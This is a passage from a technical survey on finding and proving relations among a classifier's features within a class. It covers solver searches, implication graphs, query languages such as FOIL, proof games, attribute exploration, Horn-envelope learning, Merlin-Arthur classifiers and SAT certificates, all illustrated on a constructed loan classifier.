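Here, the solver's second witness happened to have the smallest possible difference. With real numbers, the solver could instead return 10.5, then 10.25, and so on without end. To prevent this, the program can halve the remaining interval at each step and stop when it is narrow enough, or use an SMT solver that minimizes a quantity directly.

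### Longer conditions

The number of candidates grows quickly with the length of the conditions. With n yes/no features, there are C(n, k) × 2ᵏ conjunctions of exactly k literals, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features. For 20 features, the totals are:

| Maximum number of literals | Conditions | Pairs of conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 780 |
| 2 | 800 | 319,600 |
| 3 | 9,920 | 49,198,240 |
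| 4 | 87,440 | 3,822,833,080 |

Hashing makes the search for equivalences manageable up to a point. With conditions of up to three literals, the program computes 9,920 signatures and only has to consider pairs in the same group, instead of all 49 million pairs.

When searching for incompatibilities, the program should test short combinations before long ones. If no approved applicant is both employed and backed by a guarantor, the program can skip every longer combination that includes both conditions, such as employed, backed by a guarantor and a home owner. With 20 features, each impossible pair of literals rules out 36 combinations of three. In the loan classifier, 13 of the 32 combinations of three literals are impossible among approved applicants, but all 13 contain an impossible pair, so testing combinations of three finds no new incompatibilities.

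A search limited to pairs can miss relations among three literals. In the earlier even-number classifier, all pairs of features are logically independent, but four combinations of three literals are impossible among approved applicants.

If the solver decides every candidate, the list is complete for the chosen language. The tester can then report that the class has no other incompatibilities of up to, say, three literals, which sampling cannot establish. If some candidates remain undecided, the report has to list them.

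### Implication and exclusion graphs

A complete and correct list can still be too long to read. Software engineers had this problem with product lines, which are families of products built from a common set of parts. A formula defines which combinations of parts make a valid product, much as a class formula defines which combinations of values put an input in a class. *Feature Diagrams and Logics* (Czarnecki and Wąsowski, 2007) shows how to turn such a formula into a readable diagram.

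Their method builds an implication graph, in which an arrow leads from one part to another if every valid product with the first part also has the second. It also looks for pairs of parts that never appear together in a valid product. These pairs can form a separate exclusion graph, in which a line connects the two parts of each pair.

In their example, a product that includes a car must also include a body, an engine and a gearbox. The engine is electric, gas or both, and the gearbox is either manual or automatic. Keyless entry is optional and requires power locks, which are also optional. These rules give 37 implications from one part to another. Many are repetitive. For example, a gas engine implies a car, a body and a gearbox.

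To reduce the graph, the method first finds groups of parts in which following arrows leads from any part to any other. Implication is transitive, so the parts in such a group are all equivalent, and the method merges them into one node. Here it merges car, body, engine and gearbox. It then performs a transitive reduction, which deletes every arrow that follows from a chain of others. For example, keyless entry implies power locks, and power locks imply a car, so the method deletes the arrow from keyless entry to the car. The resulting graph has one group of four parts and only six arrows. Because merging has removed all cycles, the reduction is unique, and formulas with the same meaning always produce the same graph.

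To apply this to a classifier, we use literals as nodes so that the graph can also express what follows from a feature's absence. Because an incompatibility is also an implication, the four incompatibilities in the loan classifier give eight arrows, two each. "Employed" and "no guarantor" merge into one node, and "not employed" and "has a guarantor" merge into another. Two arrows remain:

{¬E, G} → O

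¬O → {E, ¬G}

Each is the contrapositive of the other, so one is enough. The four incompatibilities therefore reduce to one equivalence and one implication.

The graph can also save solver calls during the search. Once the solver has proved that "not employed" implies "has a guarantor" and that "has a guarantor" implies "home owner", the program can conclude that "not employed" implies "home owner" without another call. This would have reduced the earlier run from six calls to five.

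Before building the graph, Czarnecki and Wąsowski remove parts that no valid product contains, since these would imply everything. The equivalent step for a classifier is to remove conditions that are constant within the class and report them separately. Their method also finds implications with several alternatives on the right, such as "an engine is electric or gas". It keeps only the shortest, because adding an alternative to a true implication always gives another true one. Finding these shortest implications takes the most computation of any step.

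Czarnecki and Wąsowski use binary decision diagrams instead of a SAT solver. For each part, their program restricts the diagram to products that contain that part and computes which values every other part can still take. The chosen part implies any part that can only be present and excludes any part that can only be absent. This takes one pass per part instead of one per pair of parts. They expect that a SAT solver could perform all the same operations, but they did not try it.

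Logic cannot determine which of several equivalent conditions to show the reader. In the car example, "car" and "body" are equivalent, and only knowledge of cars explains why a diagram should put the body under the car and not the reverse. Similarly, the graph for the loan classifier gives no reason to report "employed" instead of "no guarantor". The program should also keep the full list of findings available, since an auditor may care most about an implication that was pruned because it follows from two others.

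### A study of learned rules

Solvers have already searched for relations between conditions in hundreds of trained models, but not for relations within a class. In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) studied decision sets, which are unordered collections of if-then rules. They also studied decision trees, treating each path as a rule.

Their first test is for negative overlap, which occurs when two rules with different predictions apply to the same input. If L₁ and L₂ are the conditions of the two rules and B is the background constraint, the rules overlap exactly when B ∧ L₁ ∧ L₂ is satisfiable. This is the incompatibility test without a class formula. In their example, one rule predicts class 1, and its conditions include a weight above 80. Another predicts class 0 for a size above 120 and a weight below 85. An input with a size of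 130 and a weight of 82 can satisfy both rules, so the model needs a way to choose between their predictions.

The other tests look for redundancy. A whole rule is redundant if every input it covers is also covered by other rules with the same prediction. A single literal in a rule can be redundant in two ways:

- It is locally redundant if the rest of the rule already entails it. For example, if the background constraint states that only people aged 18 or over have a salary, a rule that requires a salary does not need to add "age over 10".
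- It is globally redundant if dropping it extends the rule only to inputs that other rules with the same prediction already cover. For example, "size is not 140" is unnecessary if another rule makes the same prediction for everyone with a salary and a size of 140.

Both are entailments between conditions, and the solver proves each by returning "unsatisfiable". If a model has no negative overlap and no redundant literals, and its rules consist of single feature values, any rule that applies to an input is an abductive explanation of the decision. A person could then read explanations directly from the rules.

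Siala and colleagues trained models on datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection, with sizes from 100 examples to several million. They used two programs that learn decision sets, Orange and Boomer, and two that learn trees, scikit-learn and Interpretable AI (IAI). IAI searches for optimal trees, while scikit-learn builds them greedily, one split at a time. Another program automatically generated the background constraints that keep conditions on the same feature consistent. Each model had a limit of one hour on a laptop-class processor:

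| Models | Number | Timed out | Average number of rules | With locally redundant literals | With globally redundant literals | Average seconds to find redundant literals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn, classification | 196 | 21 | 35 | 123 | 175 | 94 |
| scikit-learn, regression | 28 | 8 | 70 | 20 | 0 | 879 |
| IAI, classification | 177 | 0 | 17 | 82 | 135 | 19 |
| IAI, regression | 28 | 0 | 56 | 25 | 2 | 333 |
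| Orange | 127 | 12 | 175 | 1 | 13 | 10 |
| Boomer | 180 | 16 | 97 | 6 | 20 | 21 |

Of the 736 models, 57 reached the time limit. All 175 scikit-learn classification trees that finished had globally redundant literals, which made up a third of their literals on average. In the affected IAI classification trees, the average was 10%. Regression trees had almost no global redundancy because they predict numbers, so two paths rarely have the same prediction.

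Trees cannot have negative overlap because every input follows exactly one path. In the Orange models, about half of all pairs of rules with different predictions overlapped, and in the Boomer models 99% did. This is by design in Boomer, which combines the votes of many overlapping rules. Finding all overlaps took 76 seconds on average for Orange models and less than a second for Boomer models.

The algorithm for overlaps makes a separate solver call for each pair of rules with different predictions and does not reuse the inputs it finds. The search loop could avoid many of these calls, because an input that satisfies ten rules for one class and eight for another proves 80 overlaps at once. Such inputs should be easy to find in models with as much overlap as Boomer's. The loop would help less in the search for redundant literals, because each redundant literal still requires its own proof.

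The same tests can show whether explanations contradict each other. Siala and colleagues used Anchors, a sampling method, to generate explanations for four types of model on three datasets about income, repeat offending and loans. All 12 combinations of model and dataset produced conflicting rules. Among pairs of rules with different predictions, the proportion that overlapped ranged from 0.25% for a random forest on repeat offending to 9.38% for logistic regression on loans.

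These run times suggest that searching over pairs of conditions is practical for models with tens or hundreds of rules. Searching within a class could take longer, because each query must also include the class formula.

### FOIL

A tester can use a query language instead of writing a new program for each kind of question. *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (Arenas, Baez and colleagues, 2021) introduced one such language, FOIL (first-order interpretability logic), for classifiers with yes/no features and two classes. Its variables range over partial inputs, in which each feature is 1, 0 or ⊥ (unspecified). The loan classifier has 3⁴ = 81 partial inputs, 16 of which are complete.

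FOIL has only two basic predicates. Pos(x) is true if x is a complete input that the classifier accepts. The other, x ⊆ y, is true if y agrees with x on every value that x specifies. For example, (1, ⊥) ⊆ (1, 0) is true and (1, ⊥) ⊆ (0, 0) is false. Formulas combine these with "and", "or", "not", "there is" (∃) and "for all" (∀).

The 2021 paper opens with a loan model that has seven features, of which the fifth is "has kids" and the sixth is "married". The query

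∃x (Pos(x) ∧ (⊥, ⊥, ⊥, ⊥, 0, 1, ⊥) ⊆ x)

is true if the model accepts some married applicant without children. If it is false, "married" and "no children" are incompatible within the accepted class.

FOIL can express the other relations too. For the invented loan classifier, the equivalence of "employed" and "no guarantor" among approved applicants is

∀x (Pos(x) → ((1, ⊥, ⊥, ⊥) ⊆ x ↔ (⊥, 0, ⊥, ⊥) ⊆ x)).

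The logical independence of two conditions can be written as four "there is" statements joined by "and", one for each combination of truth values. Compound conditions only require more uses of "and", "or" and "not". FOIL can also express decision independence for a whole set of protected features.

How hard a query is to evaluate depends on both the query and the model. Arenas and colleagues prove that a program can evaluate a fixed query in time polynomial in the model's size if the query uses only "there is", or only "for all", and the model is a decision tree or an ordered binary decision diagram. This result covers all three relations within a class.

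Mixing the two quantifiers can make evaluation NP-hard, even for a decision tree. One example is checking whether a partial input can be completed to an accepted input that stays accepted after any change to a single feature. In the loan classifier, no approved applicant stays approved after every such change, because changing whether the applicant has a job always leads to rejection.

Even the simplest queries are hard for neural networks. Barceló, Pérez and Subercaseaux (2020) prove this for ReLU networks in *Foundations of Languages for Interpretability and Bias Detection*. A program can turn any propositional formula into such a network in polynomial time, so deciding whether the network accepts any input is as hard as SAT.

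Arenas and colleagues built a prototype and tested it on 24 decision trees trained on random data, with 10 to 350 features and up to 1,000 leaves. The 60 random queries took an average of 0.213 seconds each, and none took more than 2.5 seconds on a personal computer with 2 GB of memory. The prototype also accepts numeric conditions, but it must use thresholds from both the query and the tree. For example, if a tree groups ages 17 to 24 together, a query about people aged 18 or under splits that interval in two.

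### ExplAIner

In *ExplAIner*, Arenas and colleagues prove that no FOIL formula can define a minimum abductive explanation, the one with the fewest feature values, even if all models are decision trees. They also prove that alternating "there is" and "for all" makes queries steadily harder. The polynomial hierarchy is a sequence of complexity classes that starts with NP, and most researchers believe it keeps getting harder. For every level of it, some fixed FOIL query on decision trees is at least as hard as every problem at that level. A program therefore probably cannot answer all FOIL queries with a polynomial number of SAT calls.

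ExplAIner, the language they propose instead, adds a predicate that compares how many values two partial inputs specify. It also has the predicates AllPos(x), which is true if the classifier accepts every completion of x, and AllNeg(x), which is true if it rejects every completion. To limit complexity, a formula about the model cannot alternate unrestricted "there is" and "for all". Inside a "there is", a "for all" may range only over partial inputs that specify a single value, and there are only 2n of these for n features.

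In return, a program can evaluate any ExplAIner query with a number of SAT calls that depends only on the query, although each call becomes harder as the model grows. This guarantee requires that AllPos and AllNeg take polynomial time to evaluate, which is true for decision trees and for d-DNNF circuits, the compiled form described earlier. The three relations within a class fit into ExplAIner if we replace Pos(x) with "x is complete and AllPos(x) holds".

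ExplAIner can also express part of the search. The query "there is a partial input x that specifies exactly two values and satisfies AllNeg(x)" is true if some pair of literals is incompatible within the accepted class, so the tester does not have to name the pair. However, a yes/no answer does not identify the pair, and Arenas and colleagues prove that producing answers can be harder than checking them. For some ExplAIner queries, no program can produce an answer with a polynomial number of SAT calls unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

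They therefore define a smaller language, Opt-FOIL, for queries that return a minimal solution. The program finds one solution by fixing its features one at a time, then searches for smaller ones until none exists. They prove that this takes a polynomial number of SAT calls if AllPos and AllNeg can be checked in polynomial time. Their examples explain single decisions, but the method also works for relations within a class. If the condition is AllNeg(x) and smaller means fewer specified values, the program returns a shortest list of feature values that never all occur in the same accepted input. For the loan classifier, this is a pair such as "employed, guarantor".

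In an earlier version of this work, *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2023) report that their implementation for decision trees takes seconds on trees with thousands of nodes and hundreds of features. One query finds the smallest set of features that determines the output for every input. For a tree with 500 leaves that recognizes the handwritten digit 1, this set contained only pixels around the center of the image, so changing the other pixels, even together, never changes the tree's decision.

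Neither language has a built-in background constraint, so a tester must write one into the query to exclude impossible inputs. ExplAIner's guarantee does not extend directly to random forests or neural networks, because AllPos and AllNeg are hard to evaluate for them. Compiling a forest into a d-DNNF circuit restores the guarantee, but only if the circuit is small enough to build. Otherwise, the search loop can send its queries to a SAT or SMT solver one at a time and keep whatever relations the solver proves within the time limit.

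## Interactive proof games between a prover and a challenger

When a solver proves a relation, it returns only "unsatisfiable", so someone who doubts the relation cannot see why it holds or examine only the part they question. A proof game breaks the claim into smaller ones. A prover defends the claim, a challenger chooses which part to attack, and the game ends with a question simple enough to settle directly.

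No published work appears to apply such a game to relations between a classifier's features. *A proof of concept on dialogue games for explainable artificial intelligence* is close in subject. It presents a dialogue game that explains a rule-based classifier's decisions to a user, and it reports a study with human participants, but the game does not prove anything about the classifier.

*Elenchus* (Allen, 2026) presents a system that comes closer in its logic. A person states what they accept and deny about a topic, and a language model points out possible conflicts. The person can retract a statement, refine it or contest the conflict. If they accept the conflict, the system records that nobody can coherently assert all statements in one set while denying all statements in another. In one session on PROV-O, a web standard for describing where data comes from, the system brought out conflicts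 that matched documented decisions by the standard's designers. A relation counts in Elenchus because a person accepts it, whereas in a game about a classifier, whether a relation holds depends on the inputs.

The game below is therefore an adaptation from proof theory, and its plays on the loan classifier are constructed.

### The evaluation game

In the simplest logic game, the prover claims that a single formula is true of a single input. If the formula is an "and", the challenger picks one of its parts and the game continues with that part. If it is an "or", the prover picks. If it is a negation, the players swap roles and continue with the formula inside it. When only a single feature is left, the players check the input to see who has won. According to *The Strategic Balance of Games in Logic* (2022), the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka was probably the first to formulate this game explicitly.

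Approved input 6 of the loan classifier is an applicant over 60 who has a guarantor and a home but no job. In the game for this input and the formula E ∨ (G ∧ O), the prover picks G ∧ O because E is false. The challenger can then pick G or O, and loses either way because both are true. In general, the prover has a winning strategy, a way to win whatever the challenger does, exactly when the formula is true of the input.

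A relation within a class concerns many inputs, which makes "or" harder for the prover. Every approved applicant has a job or a guarantor, so the prover can win the evaluation game for E ∨ G on each of the six approved inputs by choosing E on the first four and G on the last two. If the prover has to choose without knowing the input, neither choice is guaranteed to win. *Inferentialist Game Semantics (Extended Abstract)* (2026) describes a similar problem in a game for another logic, where a player can win an "or" without having a winning strategy for either part.

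### A game for all inputs in a class

Freiman, Olarte and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning About Group Polarization*, solve this problem by letting the prover make backup copies of a position. The prover can then pick E in one copy and G in the other, and needs to win only one copy for each input. Their game is about friends and enemies in social networks, but its rules for "and", "or" and "not" are general. They prove that the prover has a winning strategy exactly when the claim is true in all models, and that winning strategies correspond to proofs in a sequent calculus, a formal proof system.

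A sequent has a list of conditions on each side of an arrow. In the adapted game, the sequent

E, A ⇒ G, O

means that every input in the class that satisfies all the conditions on the left satisfies at least one on the right. If the right side is empty, no input in the class satisfies everything on the left. The incompatibility of "employed" and "has a guarantor" is therefore E, G ⇒, with nothing after the arrow. If the left side is empty, every input in the class satisfies at least one condition on the right.

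The prover chooses which compound condition to break up next, and its main connective determines what happens:

| Condition | On the left | On the right |
|---|---|---|
| p ∧ q | Replace it with p and q | The challenger picks p or q to replace it |
| p ∨ q | The challenger picks p or q to replace it | Replace it with p and q |
| ¬p | Move p to the right | Move p to the left |
| p → q | The challenger picks: either q replaces it, or it goes and p joins the right side | Move p to the left and keep q on the right |

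The rule for "or" on the right keeps both possibilities open, so it replaces the backup copies. When no compound conditions remain, the players ask a solver for an input in the class that satisfies every condition on the left and none on the right. The challenger wins if the solver returns such an input, and the prover wins if it reports that none exists.

Only this last query uses the class formula and any background constraint. Freiman and colleagues use the same separation. Their game has two versions, one of which requires any two people to be friends or enemies, and the versions differ only in who wins at the end.

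The game gives correct results because its rules neither create nor lose counterexamples. An input violates a sequent if it belongs to the class and satisfies everything on the left and nothing on the right. Where the challenger has a choice, an input violates the sequent exactly when it violates at least one of the two options. The other rules leave the set of violating inputs unchanged. A witness at the end of the game therefore refutes the original claim. If the original claim is false, a challenger who knows a counterexample can always pick an option that the counterexample violates.

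### Two plays on the loan classifier

The claim that "employed" is equivalent to "no guarantor" among approved applicants starts as

⇒ (E → ¬G) ∧ (¬G → E).

The challenger picks one of the two implications. If it is E → ¬G, the game continues with E ⇒ ¬G and then E, G ⇒. The solver looks for an approved applicant with both a job and a guarantor, and finds none. If the challenger picks ¬G → E, the game reaches ⇒ E, G, and the solver looks for an approved applicant with neither. It finds none here either, so the prover wins whichever implication the challenger picks, and the equivalence holds.

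Now suppose the prover claims that every approved applicant who has a guarantor or is over 60 owns a home:

⇒ (G ∨ A) → O.

After one step this becomes G ∨ A ⇒ O, and the challenger must pick G or A. If the challenger picks G, the solver searches for an approved applicant with a guarantor and no home and finds none, so the prover wins this play even though the claim is false. If the challenger picks A, the solver can return approved input 2, an employed applicant over 60 with no guarantor and no home.

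To prove the claim, the prover must therefore win at every end point the challenger could reach, not just one. If the left side contains ten conditions of the form p ∨ q, there are up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 end points. One solver query about the whole claim is usually faster, so the game is better used to understand or question a result.

The players can also do without the solver if they put the class formula itself on the left. The incompatibility of E and G becomes

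(E ∧ ¬G) ∨ (¬E ∧ G ∧ O), E, G ⇒.

The challenger picks one of the two approval rules. The first leads to E, G ⇒ G, and the second to E, G, O ⇒ E. In each, one condition appears on both sides, so no input can violate it. In words, an applicant approved under the first rule has no guarantor, and an applicant approved under the second has no job. The tree of all such plays is a complete proof, which a program can check node by node, as unicode-fol-kit's *Source code for unicode_fol_kit.atp.sequent* does for sequent proofs in general. For a forest with thousands of paths, the tree would be too large for anyone to read.

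### What the challenger learns

An auditor who worries about older applicants can go straight to the part of a claim that mentions age. If that part fails, the auditor gets a specific applicant and the exact subclaim that applicant violates. If it holds, the auditor learns a smaller fact that may be easier to compare with the bank's policy than the whole claim. But no experiment has tested whether people understand a classifier better after such a game than after reading a solver's answer.

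Counterexamples can also reveal a bad move by the prover. Suppose the prover simplifies ⇒ E, G to ⇒ E, which the rules above do not allow but many sequent calculi do. The new claim is that every approved applicant is employed. Approved input 5 refutes this claim but not the original one, because input 5 has a guarantor. *The Sequent Calculus Trainer with Automated Reasoning* (2018), about a program that helps students find proofs, uses counterexamples to detect such mistakes. If a counterexample appears after a step that started from a true sequent, the step was a mistake. A game that allows such simplifications has to check each witness against the original claim.

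FAU's *Dialogue Logic* describes an older family of dialogue games in which different rules lead to different logics. Under one set of rules, the prover can win exactly the formulas provable in intuitionistic logic, which does not accept "p or not p" as a general law. These rules would be too strict for a classifier with yes/no features, because every applicant is either employed or not.

### Attribute exploration

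Someone has to supply the claim in the sequent game, whereas in a query game a learner proposes claims and a teacher confirms or refutes them. *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* (2026) treats this as a game in which the teacher has a secret, such as a number that the learner guesses from the answers "too low" and "too high".

The mathematician Bernhard Ganter developed attribute exploration, a query game about implications. The program starts with a table of known examples and asks whether an implication that holds in the table also holds in general. The teacher, normally a human expert, either confirms the implication or supplies a counterexample, which becomes a new row. In an example about vehicles from *Introduction to Formal Concept Analysis and Its Applications in Information Retrieval* (2017), the program asks whether everything that can move underwater can also move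 by water. The expert, who can think only of submarines, confirms that it can.

*Triadic Exploration and Exploration with Multiple Experts* (2021) notes that the basic method needs an expert who can answer every question correctly. This is a lot to ask of a person, but a solver with the class formula can do it as long as it doesn't run out of time. Take the sample of four approved applicants from the loan classifier, inputs 1, 3, 4 and 5. If the program goes through sets of conditions from small to large, the exploration is short:

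| Question about approved applicants | Solver's answer |
|---|---|
| Does "guarantor" imply "home owner"? | Yes |
| Does "over 60" imply "employed" and "home owner"? | No, input 2 is a counterexample |
| Does "over 60" imply "employed"? | No, input 6 is a counterexample |
| Do "employed", "guarantor" and "home owner" together imply "over 60"? | Yes, because no approved applicant has all three |

If only unnegated conditions count as attributes, the two confirmed implications form the smallest implication base for the whole class. The sample alone also supported a third implication, about applicants over 60, but the exploration removed it. *Towards Collaborative Conceptual Exploration* (2017) explains that the method always ends with such a base, so it covers implications of every length. The search loop of the previous section covers only the candidates on its list. However, if even one question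 goes unanswered, the whole base may be incomplete.

Attribute exploration is still used mainly to organize knowledge about a domain. For example, *Verifiable Knowledge Expansion through Retrieval-Grounded Formal Concept Analysis* (2026) uses it to study which symptoms of rare ataxias, a group of movement disorders, imply others. The reported work on trained models comes from exact learning, a related field.

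### Exact learning

In Dana Angluin's exact learning model, the learner tries to identify an unknown formula by asking two kinds of question. A membership query asks whether a particular input satisfies the formula. An equivalence query proposes a complete hypothesis, and the teacher either accepts it or returns an input that the hypothesis gets wrong. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) points out that such an input also shows whether the hypothesis wrongly excludes or wrongly includes it.

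A membership query to a classifier means running it on an input. An equivalence query is harder, but a solver can answer it by looking for an input that satisfies D ⊕ H, where D is the class formula and H is the hypothesis. Researchers have done this for binarized neural networks that recognize handwritten digits, using a SAT solver as the teacher. The learner built a decision diagram that matches the network exactly on a chosen region of inputs.

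Angluin and colleagues also found an efficient algorithm for Horn formulas. A Horn rule has unnegated conditions on the left and at most one on the right, such as "guarantor implies home owner". If the right side is empty, the conditions on the left cannot all be true at once. According to *Probably approximately correct learning of Horn envelopes from queries* (2018), for m rules and n variables, the algorithm needs a number of equivalence queries that grows at most in proportion to mn and a number of membership queries that grows at most in proportion to m²n.

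Most classifiers do not follow Horn rules exactly. If two inputs satisfy a Horn formula, so does their intersection, the input that has only the features they share. Approved inputs 1 and 5 share no features, so their intersection is an applicant who has no job, guarantor or home and is not over 60. The loan classifier rejects this applicant, but no Horn rule that is true of the approved class can exclude them, so Angluin's algorithm can get the same counterexample repeatedly and never finish.

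In *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models*, Blum, Koudijs and colleagues (2023) adapt the algorithm to such cases so that it learns the Horn envelope, the set of all Horn rules that the class obeys. For the loan classifier, these rules all follow from "guarantor implies home owner" and the incompatibility of "employed" and "guarantor", the same two facts that attribute exploration found. The six approved inputs satisfy both rules, but so do four that the classifier rejects. As with the implication base, expressing that every approved applicant has a job or a guarantor would require an extra variable for the negation of each feature.

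To avoid endless repetition, the algorithm remembers the positive examples it has seen. When a rejected input turns out to be an intersection of approved ones, the algorithm excludes it with the weakest possible rule that isn't Horn. For the applicant with no features, this rule is E ∨ G ∨ O ∨ A. Blum and colleagues prove that the algorithm needs at most

(2n + 1)(m + k)

equivalence queries for n variables, m rules in the envelope and k rejected inputs that satisfy it. With 100 variables, 50 rules and k = 0, this is 10,050 queries, although there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs. But k can be exponentially large. They also prove that learning Horn envelopes in polynomial time is at least as hard as learning arbitrary formulas in CNF, for which no efficient method is known.

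They applied the algorithm to BERT-based language models, which predict missing words. Each example uses 26 yes/no variables to specify a person's birth period, continent, occupation and gender. The program turns the example into a sentence such as "[blank] was born after 1970 in Africa and is a dancer", and the model's choice of pronoun determines the answer to the membership query. The extracted rules showed gender biases linked to occupations, in line with earlier studies of these models. Of the reported uses of query games, this is the closest to searching for relations within a class.

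However, the rules were only tested on samples, not proved. Blum and colleagues had no class formula, so they replaced each equivalence query with a batch of random examples, and the algorithm accepted a hypothesis if it was right about the whole batch. The rules also depend on the template, because changing the tense of a sentence can change the associations a model shows.

### Merlin-Arthur classifiers

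In an interactive proof, a verifier with little computing power checks the claims of a powerful, untrusted prover. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) applies this idea to neural networks by training one network to give evidence and another to judge it. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) uses three players and proves a bound on how informative the evidence is.

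Arthur is a classifier that sees only a small part of each input. Merlin selects this part to lead Arthur to the right class, while Morgana selects a part to lead him to the wrong one. Arthur doesn't know who made the selection and may answer "don't know". Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur could settle on a code. For example, sea and sky may appear equally often in pictures of boats and islands, so neither indicates the class. But if Merlin always selects sea for boats and sky for islands, Arthur can still classify every picture correctly. Morgana can exploit this code by selecting the sky in a picture of a boat, which leads Arthur to answer "island".

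Two measured error rates describe how well this works. The completeness error ε_c is the proportion of inputs for which Merlin fails to get the right answer from Arthur. The soundness error ε_s is the proportion for which Morgana gets a wrong answer other than "don't know". Both refer to the worse of the two classes. The bound concerns the precision of Merlin's selections, the probability that another input with the same selected values belongs to the same class. If the two classes are equally common, the average precision is at least

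1 − ε_c − r / (1 − ε_c + r), where r = κε_s / α.

Here, α measures how well Morgana finds misleading evidence compared with how well Merlin finds honest evidence. The number κ measures what Wäldchen and colleagues call asymmetric feature correlation, which occurs when some features are spread over many inputs in one class but concentrated in a few in the other.

The paper illustrates κ with 14 pictures in two classes. The first class has six pictures with one fish each and one picture with six pieces of fruit. The second has six pictures with one piece of fruit each and one with six fish. Each individual fish appears once in each class, so it carries no information about the class. Yet Merlin's strategy of selecting a fish for the first class and fruit for the second fails on only two of the 14 pictures. In this example, κ is 6.

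With ε_c = 0.05, ε_s = 0.02 and α = 1, the bound on the average precision is 0.93 for κ = 1 and 0.84 for κ = 6. For κ = 50 it is 0.44, which is useless for two equally common classes. Wäldchen and colleagues cannot yet determine κ for a real dataset. They assume it is small, and conjecture that Merlin would struggle to find the features that make it large.

One experiment trained a Merlin-Arthur classifier on modified census data to accept only men. Merlin selected a single feature and was penalized for selecting sex. When training ignored soundness, Merlin concealed the discrimination by selecting education for men and working hours for women. When training required a soundness of at least 90%, Merlin went back to selecting sex. A larger penalty stopped this, but accuracy fell to 45%, about chance level, so the classifier no longer discriminated. The experiment left out marital status and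 relationship, which correlate strongly with sex and would have given Merlin another way to communicate it.

They also tested the bound on images of handwritten digits, 2 against 4 and 6 against 9. The measured precision was always above the bound. The bound was close to the measured precision when Merlin could select many pixels, but far below it when he could select very few. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) extends the theory to more than two classes and to concepts instead of pixels.

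Merlin's evidence is a condition that probably forces a class. With two classes, this gives an approximate incompatibility, because the features in the condition rarely occur together in the other class. Suppose the labels are a lender's own decisions, and 99% of applicants with both a job and a guarantor get rejected. If 20% of all applicants have both and the lender approves 40%, then 0.01 × 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.5% of approved applicants violate the incompatibility. Using the method to find incompatibilities is untested. The method guarantees precision only on average, so a particular piece of evidence can be less precise. With an average precision of 0.99, at least 90% of inputs get evidence with a precision above 0.90.

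An auditor also cannot use the method to certify an existing classifier of another kind, because Arthur has to be trained for the game. For companies that do use a classifier trained this way, for example in hiring, Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that auditors bring their own Morgana. The check is then reliable only if the auditor is as good at finding misleading evidence as the company is at finding honest evidence. This is easy for small tables, since 14 features have only 3,432 subsets of size seven, and a program can try them all.

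### Certificates for solver answers

A solver can give a weaker party exact evidence for its answer. If a query is satisfiable, a satisfying assignment is enough. If it is unsatisfiable, many SAT solvers can write a certificate, a list of steps that a much simpler program can check. The checker doesn't have to trust the solver or repeat its search.

The equivalence of "employed" and "no guarantor" has a very short certificate. The query asks for an approved applicant for whom E and G have the same value. Four of its clauses are

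(¬E ∨ ¬G), (E ∨ G), (¬E ∨ G), (E ∨ ¬G).

The first two clauses come from the approval formula and the others from the negated claim. Every clause has more than one literal, so the checker cannot start with unit resolution. The certificate therefore begins with a new clause, E. To check it, the checker assumes ¬E. The second clause then requires G and the fourth requires ¬G, which is a contradiction, so the checker accepts E. Once E is added, the first clause requires ¬G and the third requires G, and this second contradiction completes the proof.

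The standard format for such certificates is DRAT. It lists the clauses the solver learned, in order, and allows some steps that do not follow from earlier clauses but cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. In a related format, LRAT, each step also lists the earlier clauses it needs, so the checker does not have to search for them. This makes the checker simple enough that researchers have proved some LRAT checkers correct with proof assistants, which are programs for writing and checking formal proofs.

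With arithmetic, a certificate can consist of numbers. The lender in an earlier example approves an applicant exactly when income minus twice the debt is at least 10, and debt cannot be negative. To prove that income minus debt is also at least 10 for every approved applicant, we add the two inequalities:

(income − 2 × debt ≥ 10) + (debt ≥ 0) gives income − debt ≥ 10.

The certificate is the pair of multipliers, here 1 and 1, and checking it takes one addition. Whenever a set of linear inequalities over the real numbers has no solution, there are multipliers that prove it. Some SMT solvers can output proofs with such steps, although their proof formats vary more than those of SAT solvers. For a ReLU network, the proof may need separate multipliers for each combination of active and inactive units, so it can become very long.

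SAT certificates can also be huge. The one for a result about coloring the whole numbers in Pythagorean triples takes up about 200 terabytes. Queries about a small classifier are far easier, so a tester could store a certificate with every relation the search reports, or with every end point of a sequent game. The certificate proves only that the clauses have no solution, so the tester must still check the encoding separately.

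## Deciding whether a relation comes from the model, the data or the domain

A solver can prove that no approved applicant in the loan example has both a job and a guarantor, but the proof does not show how the relation arose. The bank's application form may make the combination impossible, the training data may not have included it, or the learning algorithm may have linked the two features. A few more queries can distinguish between most of these causes.

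### A diagnostic procedure

Let r be a combination of conditions that the relation rules out, N the constraints that come from the encoding (such as "exactly one housing value"), B the background constraint and D the class formula. The procedure has five steps, which the tester runs twice for an equivalence, once for each excluded combination:

1. Ask the solver for an input that satisfies N ∧ r. If there is none, the relation comes from the encoding.
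2. Add B. If N ∧ B ∧ r is unsatisfiable, the relation follows from the domain and would hold in any classifier with these features.
3. Add D. If N ∧ B ∧ D ∧ r is unsatisfiable, the relation holds within the class, and the classifier has a part in it. Otherwise it is false within the class.
4. Look for r in the training records, and note which class each matching record has.
5. Repeat step 3 for the other classes.

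The procedure is a proposal that combines tests researchers use separately. The first four steps give these patterns:

| Encoding alone | With background constraint | Within the class | Training records with r | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | – | – | – | The encoding, as with "owns" and "rents" |
| Possible | Impossible | – | None | A definition or rule of the domain, such as "pregnant implies female" |
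| Possible | Impossible | – | Some | A wrong constraint or a faulty record |
| Possible | Possible | Impossible | Some, all in other classes | A tie the model learned from the data |
| Possible | Possible | Impossible | Some in this class | A tie the model made against the data |
| Possible | Possible | Impossible | None | A guess by the model in a gap in the data, or a missing constraint |
| Possible | Possible | Possible | Some, all in other classes | A relation in the data that the classifier does not share |
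| Possible | Possible | Possible | None | A gap in the data, or a missing constraint |

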